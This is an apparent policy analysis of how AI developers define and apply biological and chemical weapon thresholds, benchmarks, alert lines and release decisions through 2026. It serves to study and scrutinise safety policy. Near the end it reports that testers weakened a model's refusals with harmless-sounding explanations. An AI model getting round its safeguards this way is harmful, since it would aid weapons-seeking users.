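The forecast for experts is extrapolated from models' performance on software tasks. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with 50% reliability. GPT-5 reached about two hours and 17 minutes in August 2025, and the length had been doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, models would reach eight hours by about April 2026. Models achieve 80% reliability only on tasks about a quarter as long, so reaching it on eight-hour tasks would take two more doublings, or eight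 months, until about December 2026. The essay takes this as a sign that models could then support experts in advanced research.

The software trend has moved at least as fast as the essay predicted. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours for 50% reliability. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so they can't properly test the later part of the forecast.

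The evidence from biology is less clear. Anterola and colleagues report that in Anthropic's trials, people using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it. The ratio was 1.97 for Opus 4.5, but the next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. The trials were small, so the differences between models may be noise. In April 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had not crossed its threshold for novel weapons. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, fell short of OpenAI's provisional reference levels on tests of biological design.

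Late 2026 has only just begun, so the forecast could still prove right. But performance on long software tasks now looks like a poor guide to when models will help experts with novel biology. The essay's thresholds are closer to the actual danger than a VCT score is, but they are so hard to measure that we can't tell whether its forecast for novices was right, even though the date has passed.

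## How written policies turn test results into thresholds

Developers have had to write their thresholds without an agreed formula for turning a score into a level of risk. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, the leading AI companies agreed to set out the thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. According to a METR count cited by Anterola and colleagues, by 2025 nine of 12 published policies had capability thresholds, nine had requirements on how often to test, and eight had conditions for halting development.

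### Words, numbers and alert lines

A developer can describe a threshold in words, such as "significant help to someone with a science degree", and have its staff judge whether the evidence as a whole shows that a model has reached it. It can instead set a numerical trigger, so that a score of 60% on a particular test, for example, requires stronger safeguards. Or it can set an alert line at a lower score, which requires closer testing but not yet additional safeguards.

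A threshold written in words still describes the danger after the tests go out of date, but two honest people can disagree about whether the same results meet it. A numerical trigger leaves less room for argument, even when the number is wrong. If a developer had tied its safeguards to the expert baseline on WMDP when the test came out in 2024, the best models would have triggered them by mid-2025, whether or not they could help anyone make a weapon. An alert line can rely on a cruder test, because a false alarm only leads to some extra testing.

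### What the main policies contain

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe their biology and chemistry thresholds in words. Anthropic's row in the table comes from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), and the other two rows come from the policy texts that Anterola and colleagues collected.

| Policy | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Can replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more |
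| OpenAI, April 2025 | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without a human |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | None |

The lower thresholds look alike, but Anterola and colleagues warn that only their wording matches, and two companies that use the same phrase may still judge the same model differently.

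The companies also measure a model's help against different baselines. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's higher threshold compares it with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline is important because help can build up in small steps. Suppose 10% of beginners succeed at a task without AI, and three successive models raise that to 13%, 16% and 19%. Each model adds only three points to the previous rate, but the third is nine points above the rate without AI. A developer that always compared its new model with the previous one might never find a significant gain.

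Google DeepMind's threshold depends on expected harm, which nobody can yet estimate with confidence for biology. In practice, the company relies on early-warning tests. Its framework sets alert thresholds for these tests, which are meant to show when a model might reach the critical level before the next round of testing.

OpenAI also pairs written thresholds with test scores. Its staff choose scores on automated tests that indicate a model may have reached a threshold, and they look more closely at any model that reaches those scores. A model at the lower threshold, called High, needs adequate safeguards before release. At the higher threshold, called Critical, it also needs them during development.

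Anthropic does not name a test or score that decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, and writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis whenever it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already publicly analysed. The chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final judgement.

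At the lower threshold, Anthropic promises to maintain a set of protections it calls ASL-3. These include filters that block dangerous requests and answers, exemptions for trusted users, a continuing search for ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model. At the higher threshold, the company plans to apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses. It recommends stronger protections for the whole industry, including security good enough to stop well-funded attackers, but doesn't commit to meeting that standard on its own.

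Four other developers use a mixture of these designs:

- Meta's framework of February 2025 starts from the outcomes the company wants to prevent. If a model would uniquely enable one of them, Meta stops development. If the model would help significantly but not be enough on its own, Meta holds back its release until safeguards have reduced the risk.
- Amazon's framework, from the same month, sets the threshold at expert-level interactive instruction that would let a non-expert reliably produce and use a weapon. Amazon reports WMDP scores for its models, but the threshold itself contains no score.
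- xAI's framework of August 2025 contains a true numerical trigger. Before release, a model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.
- The Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework of July 2025, written with Concordia AI, has yellow lines as early warnings and red lines for intolerable risk. Crossing a yellow line calls for stronger safeguards and controlled release, and crossing a red line calls for suspending development or release.

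xAI's number measures how often a model answers, and says nothing about how much it knows. A new model could score 20 points higher than the last one on VCT and still meet the limit, as long as it refused enough of the restricted questions. The rule is useful for checking safeguards, but it can't tell xAI when growing capability calls for stronger ones.

When a model crosses the Shanghai laboratory's yellow line, the developer changes how it releases the model as well as how closely it tests it. Crossing an ordinary alert line changes only the testing, so a false alarm at the yellow line has greater consequences, and the developer needs better evidence for where to put the line.

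### How Anthropic moved away from fixed tests

Anthropic has changed its policy more than once and keeps a public record of the changes. The first version, from September 2023, required the company to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in the training methods. It also required tests every three months to catch improvements made after training.

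The first version also required a sixfold safety margin in effective compute, so the tests had to trigger a warning by the time a model reached one-sixth of the dangerous level. A model just short of triggering the warning would be tested again after at most a fourfold increase in effective compute, when it would still be at least a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level.

That factor could correspond to quite a short time. A footnote to Anthropic's current policy uses the example of effective compute growing ninefold in a year. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes about 7.6 months and a sixfold increase about 9.8, so a warning at the last possible moment would leave just over two months to prepare. The three-month tests would come sooner and leave nearly seven months.

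It was hard to know whether a test gave a warning that early. Nobody could say with confidence that a model scoring 50% today would score 70% with six times the effective compute. In an October 2024 review of how well it had followed the policy, available on its website, Anthropic (2026) reported that the tests in one unnamed domain had not been designed to establish the margin. Staff had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Some tests had also lacked basic elicitation, such as asking the model to reason step by step. Poor elicitation reduces the safety margin without anyone noticing, because the model is closer to being dangerous than its score suggests.

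Version 2.0, released with that review, dropped the factor of six and the prespecified tests. It instead required Anthropic to make a positive case that each model was far enough from the thresholds. The new version kept the fourfold rule but let six months of improvements after training accumulate between full assessments, because the three-month schedule had forced staff to choose frequent tests over better ones.

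The same version introduced a "checkpoint" for models that can act autonomously. Reaching it would lead to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards, but wouldn't require the safeguards themselves. The checkpoint served as an alert line, although it didn't apply to biology.

In March 2025, version 2.1 added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. It also dropped a promise to define the tests for the next level of danger before building models at the current one.

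Anterola and colleagues say that version 3.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from April 2026, differs from earlier versions because it does not specify the tests that would show a threshold had been crossed. According to the company's own record, most of that change came 18 months earlier, in version 2.0. Even the original policy was less specific than people tend to remember. In *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, an online discussion of the 2024 revision, one commenter points out that the original never specified any test in full detail.

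The third version, a complete rewrite from February 2026, made a bigger change to what happens after a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The third version commits it to delaying development only in certain situations, which depend on what its competitors are doing.

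Anthropic's promises to delay have little to do with biology. They apply when it is developing a "highly capable" model and either has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one or has yet to match its competitors' strong safety measures. It defines "highly capable" by a separate threshold for automating AI research, so a model could cross the higher biology threshold without triggering either promise. The company says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases, but that leaves the decision to its leaders.

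### A threshold rewritten after models approached it

The scope of Anthropic's higher biology threshold depends heavily on a few words. In version 3.2 of the policy, the threshold covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to develop weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes like COVID-19.

According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledged in April 2026 that, on a very literal reading, "many models already" gave such teams significant help. The company argued that this reading didn't match the risk it had meant to describe and said it would probably revise the text, which it did in version 3.3 the following month.

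The new wording, which version 3.4 keeps, requires a model to take the place of one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading experts. A well-funded team without such an expert would have to be able to use the model to design and deploy a novel weapon from start to finish. But the new wording lowers the threshold for harm, from damage far beyond COVID-19 to damage comparable with it or worse.

The revision makes the threshold clearer. "Significant help" could describe a good literature search, while replacing a rare specialist is more definite and closer to what would worry a biosecurity expert. But Anthropic raised the required capability just after conceding that its models might meet the old threshold. The text doesn't show whether the company was correcting a mistake, avoiding an inconvenient result, or both. Because the threshold can change, what it means for a model to be "below the threshold"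 depends on the date of the policy.

### The case for dropping fixed tests

Anthropic's main argument in 2024 was that a list of tests written in advance may miss new risks or require safeguards long before a model is dangerous. The company also said its best tests changed so often that it had become impractical for its board to approve each set beforehand.

The history of biology benchmarks supports this argument. The best models scored near the top of WMDP and much of LAB-Bench within about two years. A policy that relied on those tests would have needed rewriting or would have treated every later model as dangerous. For one of its planning trials, Anthropic set a goal of a fivefold gain in participants' scores, which was arithmetically impossible. Writing that goal into the policy would have made it harder to correct.

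Anthropic also came to doubt that there is a clear threshold for biological risk. TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) reports the company's explanation that the available biology tests could neither fully rule out a high risk nor prove one, so the thresholds worked poorly as red lines. This is consistent with the human trials, which found large gains in written work but no clear gain in the laboratory.

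Anthropic gave a different argument for weakening its promise to pause. It reasons that the overall danger depends on every developer, and that if careful companies stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that the company would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. This argument doesn't depend on how reliable biology tests are, so someone could accept that fixed tests go out of date and still want a firm promise to pause, or think fixed tests remain useful and still support weakening the promise.

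### The case against

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises that others had relied on, and that this will make it harder for companies and governments to trust each other. In a companion post, he describes the new policy as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, since the company can change it at any time and judges for itself whether an argument for safety is strong. He also credits Anthropic with admitting the change openly and in advance.

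The more serious problem for anyone tracking test scores is that no result clearly counts as crossing a threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that a model released in November 2026 had not reached the higher biology threshold, but asks what higher number would have counted as reaching it. In one exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. The policy gives no way to tell whether 30 or even 100 days would have been enough.

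Repeated benchmarks also seem to play a small part in that judgement. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of an earlier decision, notes that the decision depended heavily on evaluations that need many hours of human work. The reviewers knew of no automated test for the higher threshold newer than May 2026. Human exercises are closer to the real danger, but Anthropic can't run them as often or repeat them as exactly, so they are less useful for tracking a trend.

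Uncertain evidence can also favour the developer. gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 Gap Shows Biorisk* argues that measurement difficulties create a bias towards concluding that a model has "not crossed" the threshold, and that intermediate warning levels would favour caution when the evidence is uncertain. This bias is plausible wherever a developer acts only once it has proof, but it isn't inevitable. Anthropic and OpenAI have both added safeguards at their lower thresholds while saying they weren't sure a model had reached them.

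The case against fixed lists of tests is convincing, but it doesn't justify leaving out numbers altogether. A developer could change its tests with every model and still state publicly, before each round of testing, which results would change its mind. In their reporting standard, McCaslin and colleagues already ask for thresholds to be set in advance. If a test turned out to be flawed, the developer could explain why it was setting the result aside, and readers could judge the explanation.

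### Where to put an alert line

An alert line has to leave enough time to act before models reach the dangerous level. If D is the score at which a model would be dangerous, r is the monthly rise in the best score, t is the number of months needed to retest the model and prepare safeguards, and m is a margin for error, then

alert line = D − (r × t) − m.

In a made-up example, the dangerous level on a test is 60%. Scores rise by two points a month, retesting and preparation take five months, and the margin is five points. The alert line is then 60 − 2 × 5 − 5 = 45%. A model that scores 45% should be tested more closely straight away, although it is still 15 points below the dangerous level.

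The invented values for r and m are roughly in line with results on VCT. The best OpenAI score on that test rose by about 2.1 points a month between o1 and o3, then by about 0.7 points a month between o3 and GPT-5.5. The margin of error from the choice of questions is about 5.5 points for a score near 50%. The fastest rate of recent years is the safer choice, because a developer that used the slower rate would put the alert line at about 52% instead of 45% and would get too little warning if progress sped up again.

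The table shows how the line moves when one assumption changes.

| Assumption | Calculation | Alert line |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 60 − 2 × 5 − 5 | 45% |
| Scores rise three points a month | 60 − 3 × 5 − 5 | 40% |
| The developer tests only every three months | 60 − 2 × 8 − 5 | 39% |
| Safeguards are ready, and retesting takes one month | 60 − 2 × 1 − 5 | 53% |
| Dangerous level is 50% | 50 − 2 × 5 − 5 | 35% |

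The time between tests has to be added to the five months, because if a model passes the alert line the day after a test, nobody finds out until the next one. Anthropic's original policy accounted for this delay with a sixfold safety margin, which was larger than the fourfold growth it allowed between tests.

Developers control preparation time more directly than any other part of the formula. A company that builds its filters and security before it needs them can set the alert line much closer to the dangerous level and will have fewer false alarms. The dangerous level is the least certain part. If experts can only place it between 45% and 75%, the alert line could be anywhere from 30% to 60%. This is a good reason for an alert to lead to more testing before any restrictions.

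### How saturation and sudden jumps defeat the line

The formula assumes that scores rise at the same pace as the underlying skill, which stops being true near the top of a test. Suppose errors in the answer key limit scores to about 90%, and the dangerous level is 88%. With the original rate, time and margin, the alert line is at 73%. As models approach the ceiling, scores rise by only half a point a month instead of two, and an evaluator who puts the new rate into the formula raises the alert line to 80.5%. The warning then comes later, even though the models' skill may be growing as fast as before.

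Above 88%, the evaluator would also have only two percentage points to distinguish a dangerous model from a much more dangerous one, which is less than the margin of error on most biology tests. Using log-odds would correct for some of the flattening, but only if the evaluator knew the ceiling. The better solution is to move the alert line to a harder test while models still score in the middle of the old one.

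A sudden jump causes the opposite problem. If one model scores 44% and the next scores 62%, the first is below the alert line and the second is already above the dangerous level, so the developer gets none of the five months it needs to prepare. Ordinary releases can also leave too little time, because scores rise only when a new model comes out. With a new model every four months and an average gain of two points a month, scores might go from 44% to 52% to 60%. The developer would get its first alert at 52%, only four months before the dangerous level.

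Widening the margin to 18 points would cover the jump from 44% to 62%, but it would lower the alert line to 32% and flag many more harmless models. Evaluators could instead test unfinished models during training, so that a large jump shows up as several smaller ones. Neither method helps if the jump comes after release, when users find a way to get much more out of a model than its evaluators did.

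A developer can also act on a forecast before any model reaches a threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 2026 filing in which Anthropic judged its threshold on automating AI research met, based on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. A forecast gives developers more time than an alert line does, but in biology the link between test scores and practical help is so poorly understood that a forecast is at most a rough guide.

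### How outside graders rated the policies

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) graded 12 companies' policies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54%.

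The policies did poorly on the parts that matter most for thresholds. The median score for analysing and evaluating risk was 17%, and a policy combining the best practices would have scored only 39%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Stelling and colleagues object to words such as "severe" and "acceptable" when they aren't tied to anything measurable.

Under one proposal, each threshold would pair a measurable sign of danger, such as a test score, with a measurable standard for the safeguards. If a model reaches the score, the safeguards must meet the standard, or the developer pauses. For instance, a hypothetical policy could require any model scoring above 45% on a biology test to have filters that stop 99% of dangerous requests in an independent test. The developer should use a risk model to explain why that is enough, and should build a safety margin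 into the threshold in case dangerous abilities appear unexpectedly.

This design would fill the gap in xAI's rule, which has a standard for safeguards but no matching capability score. It would also require the numbers that biology lacks. Without a defensible link between a score and the danger, a developer could set both the score and the safeguard standard and gain little more than an appearance of precision.

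Stelling and colleagues based their grading criteria on a risk management framework that some of them had proposed earlier, so companies with a different approach were likely to score badly. The grades measure whether a commitment is in the text, and a company might do more or less than it has written down. Anthropic's 34% also predates the February 2026 rewrite of its policy, so it doesn't describe the current version.

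### What the law requires

The European Union asks for more detail about thresholds than the American states do. Its AI Act places duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. A provider can show that it complies by signing the Code of Practice and giving the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets the Code's criteria.

Under the Code, signatories must define tiers of risk by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model hasn't reached. Signatories must also include a safety margin and estimate when they will build a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities. This forecasting requirement is the nearest thing in law to a duty to project a capability trend, though developers choose the test, the level of each tier and the forecasting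 method.

California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework that includes the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risks. Anterola and colleagues explain that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, define such risks by the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. Neither law sets a test score or other level of biological capability at which safeguards must begin. SB 53 also doesn't require a forecast like the one in the European Code.

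California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. A violation would be much easier to show if a company had committed to stronger safeguards at 45% on a named test than if it had committed to "appropriate" safeguards for "significant" risks. Although the law encourages developers to publish a framework, it also gives them a reason to leave out numerical thresholds.

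Anthropic now keeps its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy separate from the documents it uses to comply with laws such as SB 53. It tested its Claude Mythos 5.1 model under both that policy and a Frontier Compliance Framework. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, that the compliance framework is weaker and has no binding provisions on models the company uses internally. If California enforces only the compliance framework, Anthropic could rewrite the biology thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, or fail to follow them, without risking a fine.

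## What developers did as scores approached the thresholds

Most policies leave the final judgement to the developer, so developers' decisions show how much test scores count in practice. In the main decisions of 2025 and 2026, no developer added safeguards just because a model had passed a set score. Rising scores made it harder to show that a model was safe, and developers added safeguards once they could no longer do so.

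### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic introduced Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, ASL-3, and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's basic ones, ASL-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) gives both models' results and the cut-offs the company used to interpret them.

| Test | Anthropic's cut-off | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with people | Acceptable up to 2.8-fold, significant added risk from 5-fold | 2.53-fold | 1.70-fold |
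| Long virology task 1 | Below 0.50 rules out danger, above 0.80 rules it in | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 0.72 | 0.635 |
| VCT | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Weapons knowledge | Better than experts on 27 of 33 questions | 17 | 17 |

The results were mixed. Both models exceeded the cut-off on VCT, but so did the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had released with only the basic protections. On the weapons knowledge questions, both models scored far below the cut-off and slightly below two older Claude models, although Anthropic considered the grading unreliable. On one of the two long virology tasks, Opus 4 exceeded the cut-off for ruling danger in, but its result in the planning trial was in the range Anthropic had called acceptable.

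Anthropic decided that the trial result was too close to the cut-off to rule out the danger. This was sensible, because each group had only eight to ten people and the control group scored 25%, plus or minus 13 points. If the control group had averaged 22%, the gain would have been about 2.9-fold, above the acceptable range.

Specialists' judgement and the gap between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 seem to have mattered more than any cut-off. Biosecurity staff from the consulting firm Deloitte questioned both models over three days and found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of acquiring a weapon, while Sonnet 4's improvements were too small to matter. Some other outside testers reported that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before. Both models still made critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding.

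The trend had its clearest effect before anyone tested Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Sonnet 3.7 was well below the threshold but had improved on tests related to biological weapons. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, the company decided to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model, whether or not testing had shown they were necessary. It wanted the protections ready in time and expected to need practice running them. In effect, the company treated the rising scores as an alert, although no published number defined what would trigger one.

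According to *Activating ASL3 protections*, Anthropic's policy at the time also required the company to add protections if a model reached a threshold or if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic therefore had to act if it was no longer confident that a model was far enough below the threshold, even without showing that the model had reached it.

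Anthropic called the protections on Opus 4 provisional, without claiming to know that the model was dangerous, and said it might remove them if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, sounded more alarmed in a TIME interview quoted in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*. He said the company's modelling suggested that a user might be able to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu. In the system card, Anthropic is more cautious and says it isn't sure how gains in its tests translate into real help.

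Anthropic was much more confident that Opus 4 had not reached the next threshold, which concerned help to state weapons programmes. On automated tests of creative and computational biology, the model did about as well as Sonnet 3.7 and couldn't complete the tasks consistently. Outside specialists also thought the model was unlikely to give experts substantial help with novel threats.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

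OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and use software, as having reached its High threshold for biology and chemistry. It did the same for GPT-5 in August. OpenAI called both decisions precautionary and said it had no definitive evidence that either model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

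In April, o3 had already outscored 94% of virologists on VCT, but OpenAI did not treat it as High, so VCT scores don't explain the timing. OpenAI may have made that decision partly because its own VCT results showed no progress. As *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* points out, the o3 report used an easier form of VCT, with one correct answer per question, on which o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. On the harder form that SecureBio used, o3 scored more than eight points higher than o1. Scores on the easier form may have been close to their ceiling, so anyone relying on them would have missed a sizeable improvement.

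Few developers had a human trial to rely on in place of test scores. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies in July 2025 and credited only Anthropic with a trial. The count seems to cover only recent models, since OpenAI had run a trial with GPT-4.

Google DeepMind reported in August 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini that reasons for longer, had reached the alert level for CBRN in the company's policy, but not the threshold. Of these cases, this one comes closest to an alert level working as intended, but outsiders can't tell which result triggered the alert or how close the model was to the threshold.

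Google's scores were hard to interpret. Its June report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that scores had risen but not whether they were high. When *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* added experts' scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of the experts on three tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. The comparison on VCT is unfair to the experts because they took a harder form of the test.

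*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, a comparison posted online, found that Google's report also contained almost nothing about its safeguards, while OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence that theirs were fairly robust. xAI said it had filters but didn't explain what they were or how well they worked. If a developer can't show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, the case for releasing it depends on the safeguards, so these omissions matter as much as missing test scores.

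### Known weapons and novel ones

After adding protections to Opus 4, Anthropic mainly had to decide whether its models had reached the higher threshold. Its *Claude 4.1 System Card*, for an updated version of Opus 4, already lists rule-out tests for the next safety level. In November 2025, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 had not crossed the higher threshold, but a critical blog post titled *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025) points out that the company immediately qualified this finding.

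Confidence fell further in 2026. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz supported the model's release in February but wrote that Anthropic's evaluation process was "breaking down" and might not give the right answer for Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged a similar problem with its separate threshold for automating AI research, saying ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

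By April, Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview likely to have crossed the lower threshold, according to *Section 2*, a set of online notes on the model's system card. Anthropic now calls this threshold, which covers known weapons, CB-1. According to *CB Threat Models*, from the same notes, the model could give specific, actionable information that saved even experts substantial time. The model also got near-perfect scores on many of the tests, so Anthropic's view that the overall risk remained low depended more on judgement.

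The next major decision came in June 2026, when Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the model for general release, had not reached CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons. But *Claude Fable 5*, an online copy of the system card, calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and says that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups.

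Anthropic could admit this and still place Mythos 5 below the CB-2 threshold only because it had rewritten the threshold the month before, so that significant help no longer counted as crossing it. Under the old wording, taken literally, the same finding would have put Mythos 5 over the threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party summary, reports that Anthropic describes the new wording as a clarification, not a substantive change.

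Anthropic reached the same conclusions about Claude Opus 5 in July and Claude Opus 5.5 in September, treating both as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. For known weapons, the company now assumes that its strongest models are dangerous enough to need the protections, so the question it could not settle for Opus 4 no longer affects most of its releases.

For some models, Anthropic relies on a comparison with a stronger model it has already assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model doesn't advance capability beyond the company's most capable model. Anthropic reaches the same conclusion about Claude Sonnet 5 and thinks, with some uncertainty, that it gives limited help to people who couldn't otherwise develop biological or chemical weapons.

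This saves a lot of testing, but any mistake about the stronger model carries over to the models compared with it. A model that is weaker overall can still be better at some part of biology, so the comparison is convincing only if it covers the biology tests separately.

### When a comparison supported release

Meta gave benchmark scores a more decisive role when it released Code World Model, a relatively small open-weight model for programming. Meta assessed whether the model would add to the risk from open models that anyone could already download by comparing it with Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-Coder and gpt-oss-120b.

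| Test | Code World Model | The other three models | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 78.1% | 83.2% to 86.4% | – |
| WMDP, chemistry | 64.6% | 65.9% to 76.5% | – |
| Molecular biology | 32.7% | 38.5% to 47.4% | 33% |
| Human pathogens | 31.2% | 33.2% to 48.1% | 31% |
| VCT, text only | 23.8% | 25.7% to 40.7% | 22% |
| BioLP-Bench | 17.7% | 12.5% to 25.0% | – |

BioLP-Bench tests whether models can find the mistake in a laboratory protocol that would make the experiment fail. Code World Model beat two of the other models on it, but on every test in the table, at least one already available model scored higher. Meta concluded that releasing Code World Model was unlikely to add to the risk of catastrophe and rated the risk as "moderate" under its policy.

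This is a good use of benchmarks. Meta only needed to show that its model was no better than the alternatives, which fixed tests do well, and it could do so without knowing what score would be dangerous. If someone can already download a model that scores 41% on VCT, one that scores 24% probably gives them little extra help.

The argument has two weaknesses. Meta didn't test what the model could do if someone retrained it to improve its harmful abilities or remove its safety training, which anyone can do with an open-weight model. The company says it intends to explore such tests. The larger weakness is that the standard depends on what other developers have already released. With gpt-oss-120b available, a new model could score 40% on VCT and pass the same comparison. Once a stronger model was released, the acceptable score would rise again. The help that models provide could therefore increase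 in small steps, as it can under any policy without a fixed baseline.

Developers can also draw opposite conclusions from similar scores. Meta's Code World Model scored 23.8%, slightly above the expert average that Anthropic had used as its cut-off for Opus 4, although Meta used only the text questions. Anthropic treated passing that cut-off as a reason for concern, while Meta considered its model's score consistent with little added risk.

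### What the published reports leave out

Outsiders can use STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, to judge whether a report contains enough detail to support its conclusions. Its 28 criteria cover the relevant threat, how the evaluators built and graded the test, how they drew out the model's best performance, the model's results, the human baseline and the interpretation of the results. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so the comparison of the o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reports used 23.

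At least one report fully met eight of STREAM's 23 criteria on some test, and at least one partly met another eight. No report met the other seven. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the companies couldn't have written them to fit it. The graders had helped write the standard, but they invited each company to object to its grades before publication.

VCT appears in all three reports, and each leaves out something a reader would need.

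| | OpenAI, o3 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the test | One correct answer | Every correct statement | One correct answer |
| Experts' score given | Yes | Yes | No |
| Labelled confidence intervals | No | No | Yes |

Each company could easily close these gaps by copying what another already does. The failures common to all the reports are more serious. None of the reports gave an example question from its tests, so for a private test such as Anthropic's 33 weapons knowledge questions, readers can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan something. A developer could publish one example with the sensitive details removed. None of the reports fully described the prompting and tools behind the scores either, so readers can't judge whether a low score reflects the model's ability or the set-up.

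Developers also don't report which results would have changed their conclusions. OpenAI keeps its indicative scores private. Anthropic published a cut-off for many of its tests but no rule for combining them, so its results for Opus 4 could have supported either decision. STREAM asks developers to state such results in advance, but doesn't ask them to treat them as a binding rule.

The comparison covers three reports from a few months in 2025, and its assessment of benchmarks doesn't cover human trials or red-teaming. Those tests have often mattered more in the decisions, and Ho and Berg found them even harder to assess. They also note that the biological section of the o3 report was much shorter than those for OpenAI's earlier o1 and o3-mini, even though the newer models were closer to the threshold. Outsiders rarely learn how one company's model would do on another's private test. The planning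 trial that worried Anthropic, for example, doesn't show how o4-mini would do, though Ho and Berg consider that model about as capable as Opus 4.

### What outside testers can check

Developers have a commercial reason to find little risk, so results from independent testers deserve more trust. But those testers can learn only as much as their access allows. Before the release of GPT-5.5, SecureBio had access to two unfinished versions from 2 to 9 April 2026. It ran its written tests only on the later version. Three biologists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience also spent about 22 hours questioning the two versions.

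The biologists found the model's scientific reasoning impressive. In one case, it proposed experiments that largely matched an unpublished study. But they couldn't establish everything it knew about viruses, because it often refused questions in two of their fields. Harmless-sounding explanations sometimes weakened the refusals, but the biologists had not set out to test this systematically. SecureBio therefore couldn't say whether a determined user would get past the safeguards, and concluded that the model's potential to help experts plan remained a critical concern.

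Government institutes sometimes cover subjects that a developer doesn't test. Anthropic ran no chemistry tests of its own on Claude Opus 4 and relied on analysis by AISI and its American counterpart. Anthropic leaves the assessment of nuclear risks to the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which shares only high-level results with the company. Secrecy is reasonable there, but it means readers have to take the chemical and nuclear parts of a CBRN verdict largely on trust. The contents list of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 system card includes red-teaming with CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, for the higher threshold.

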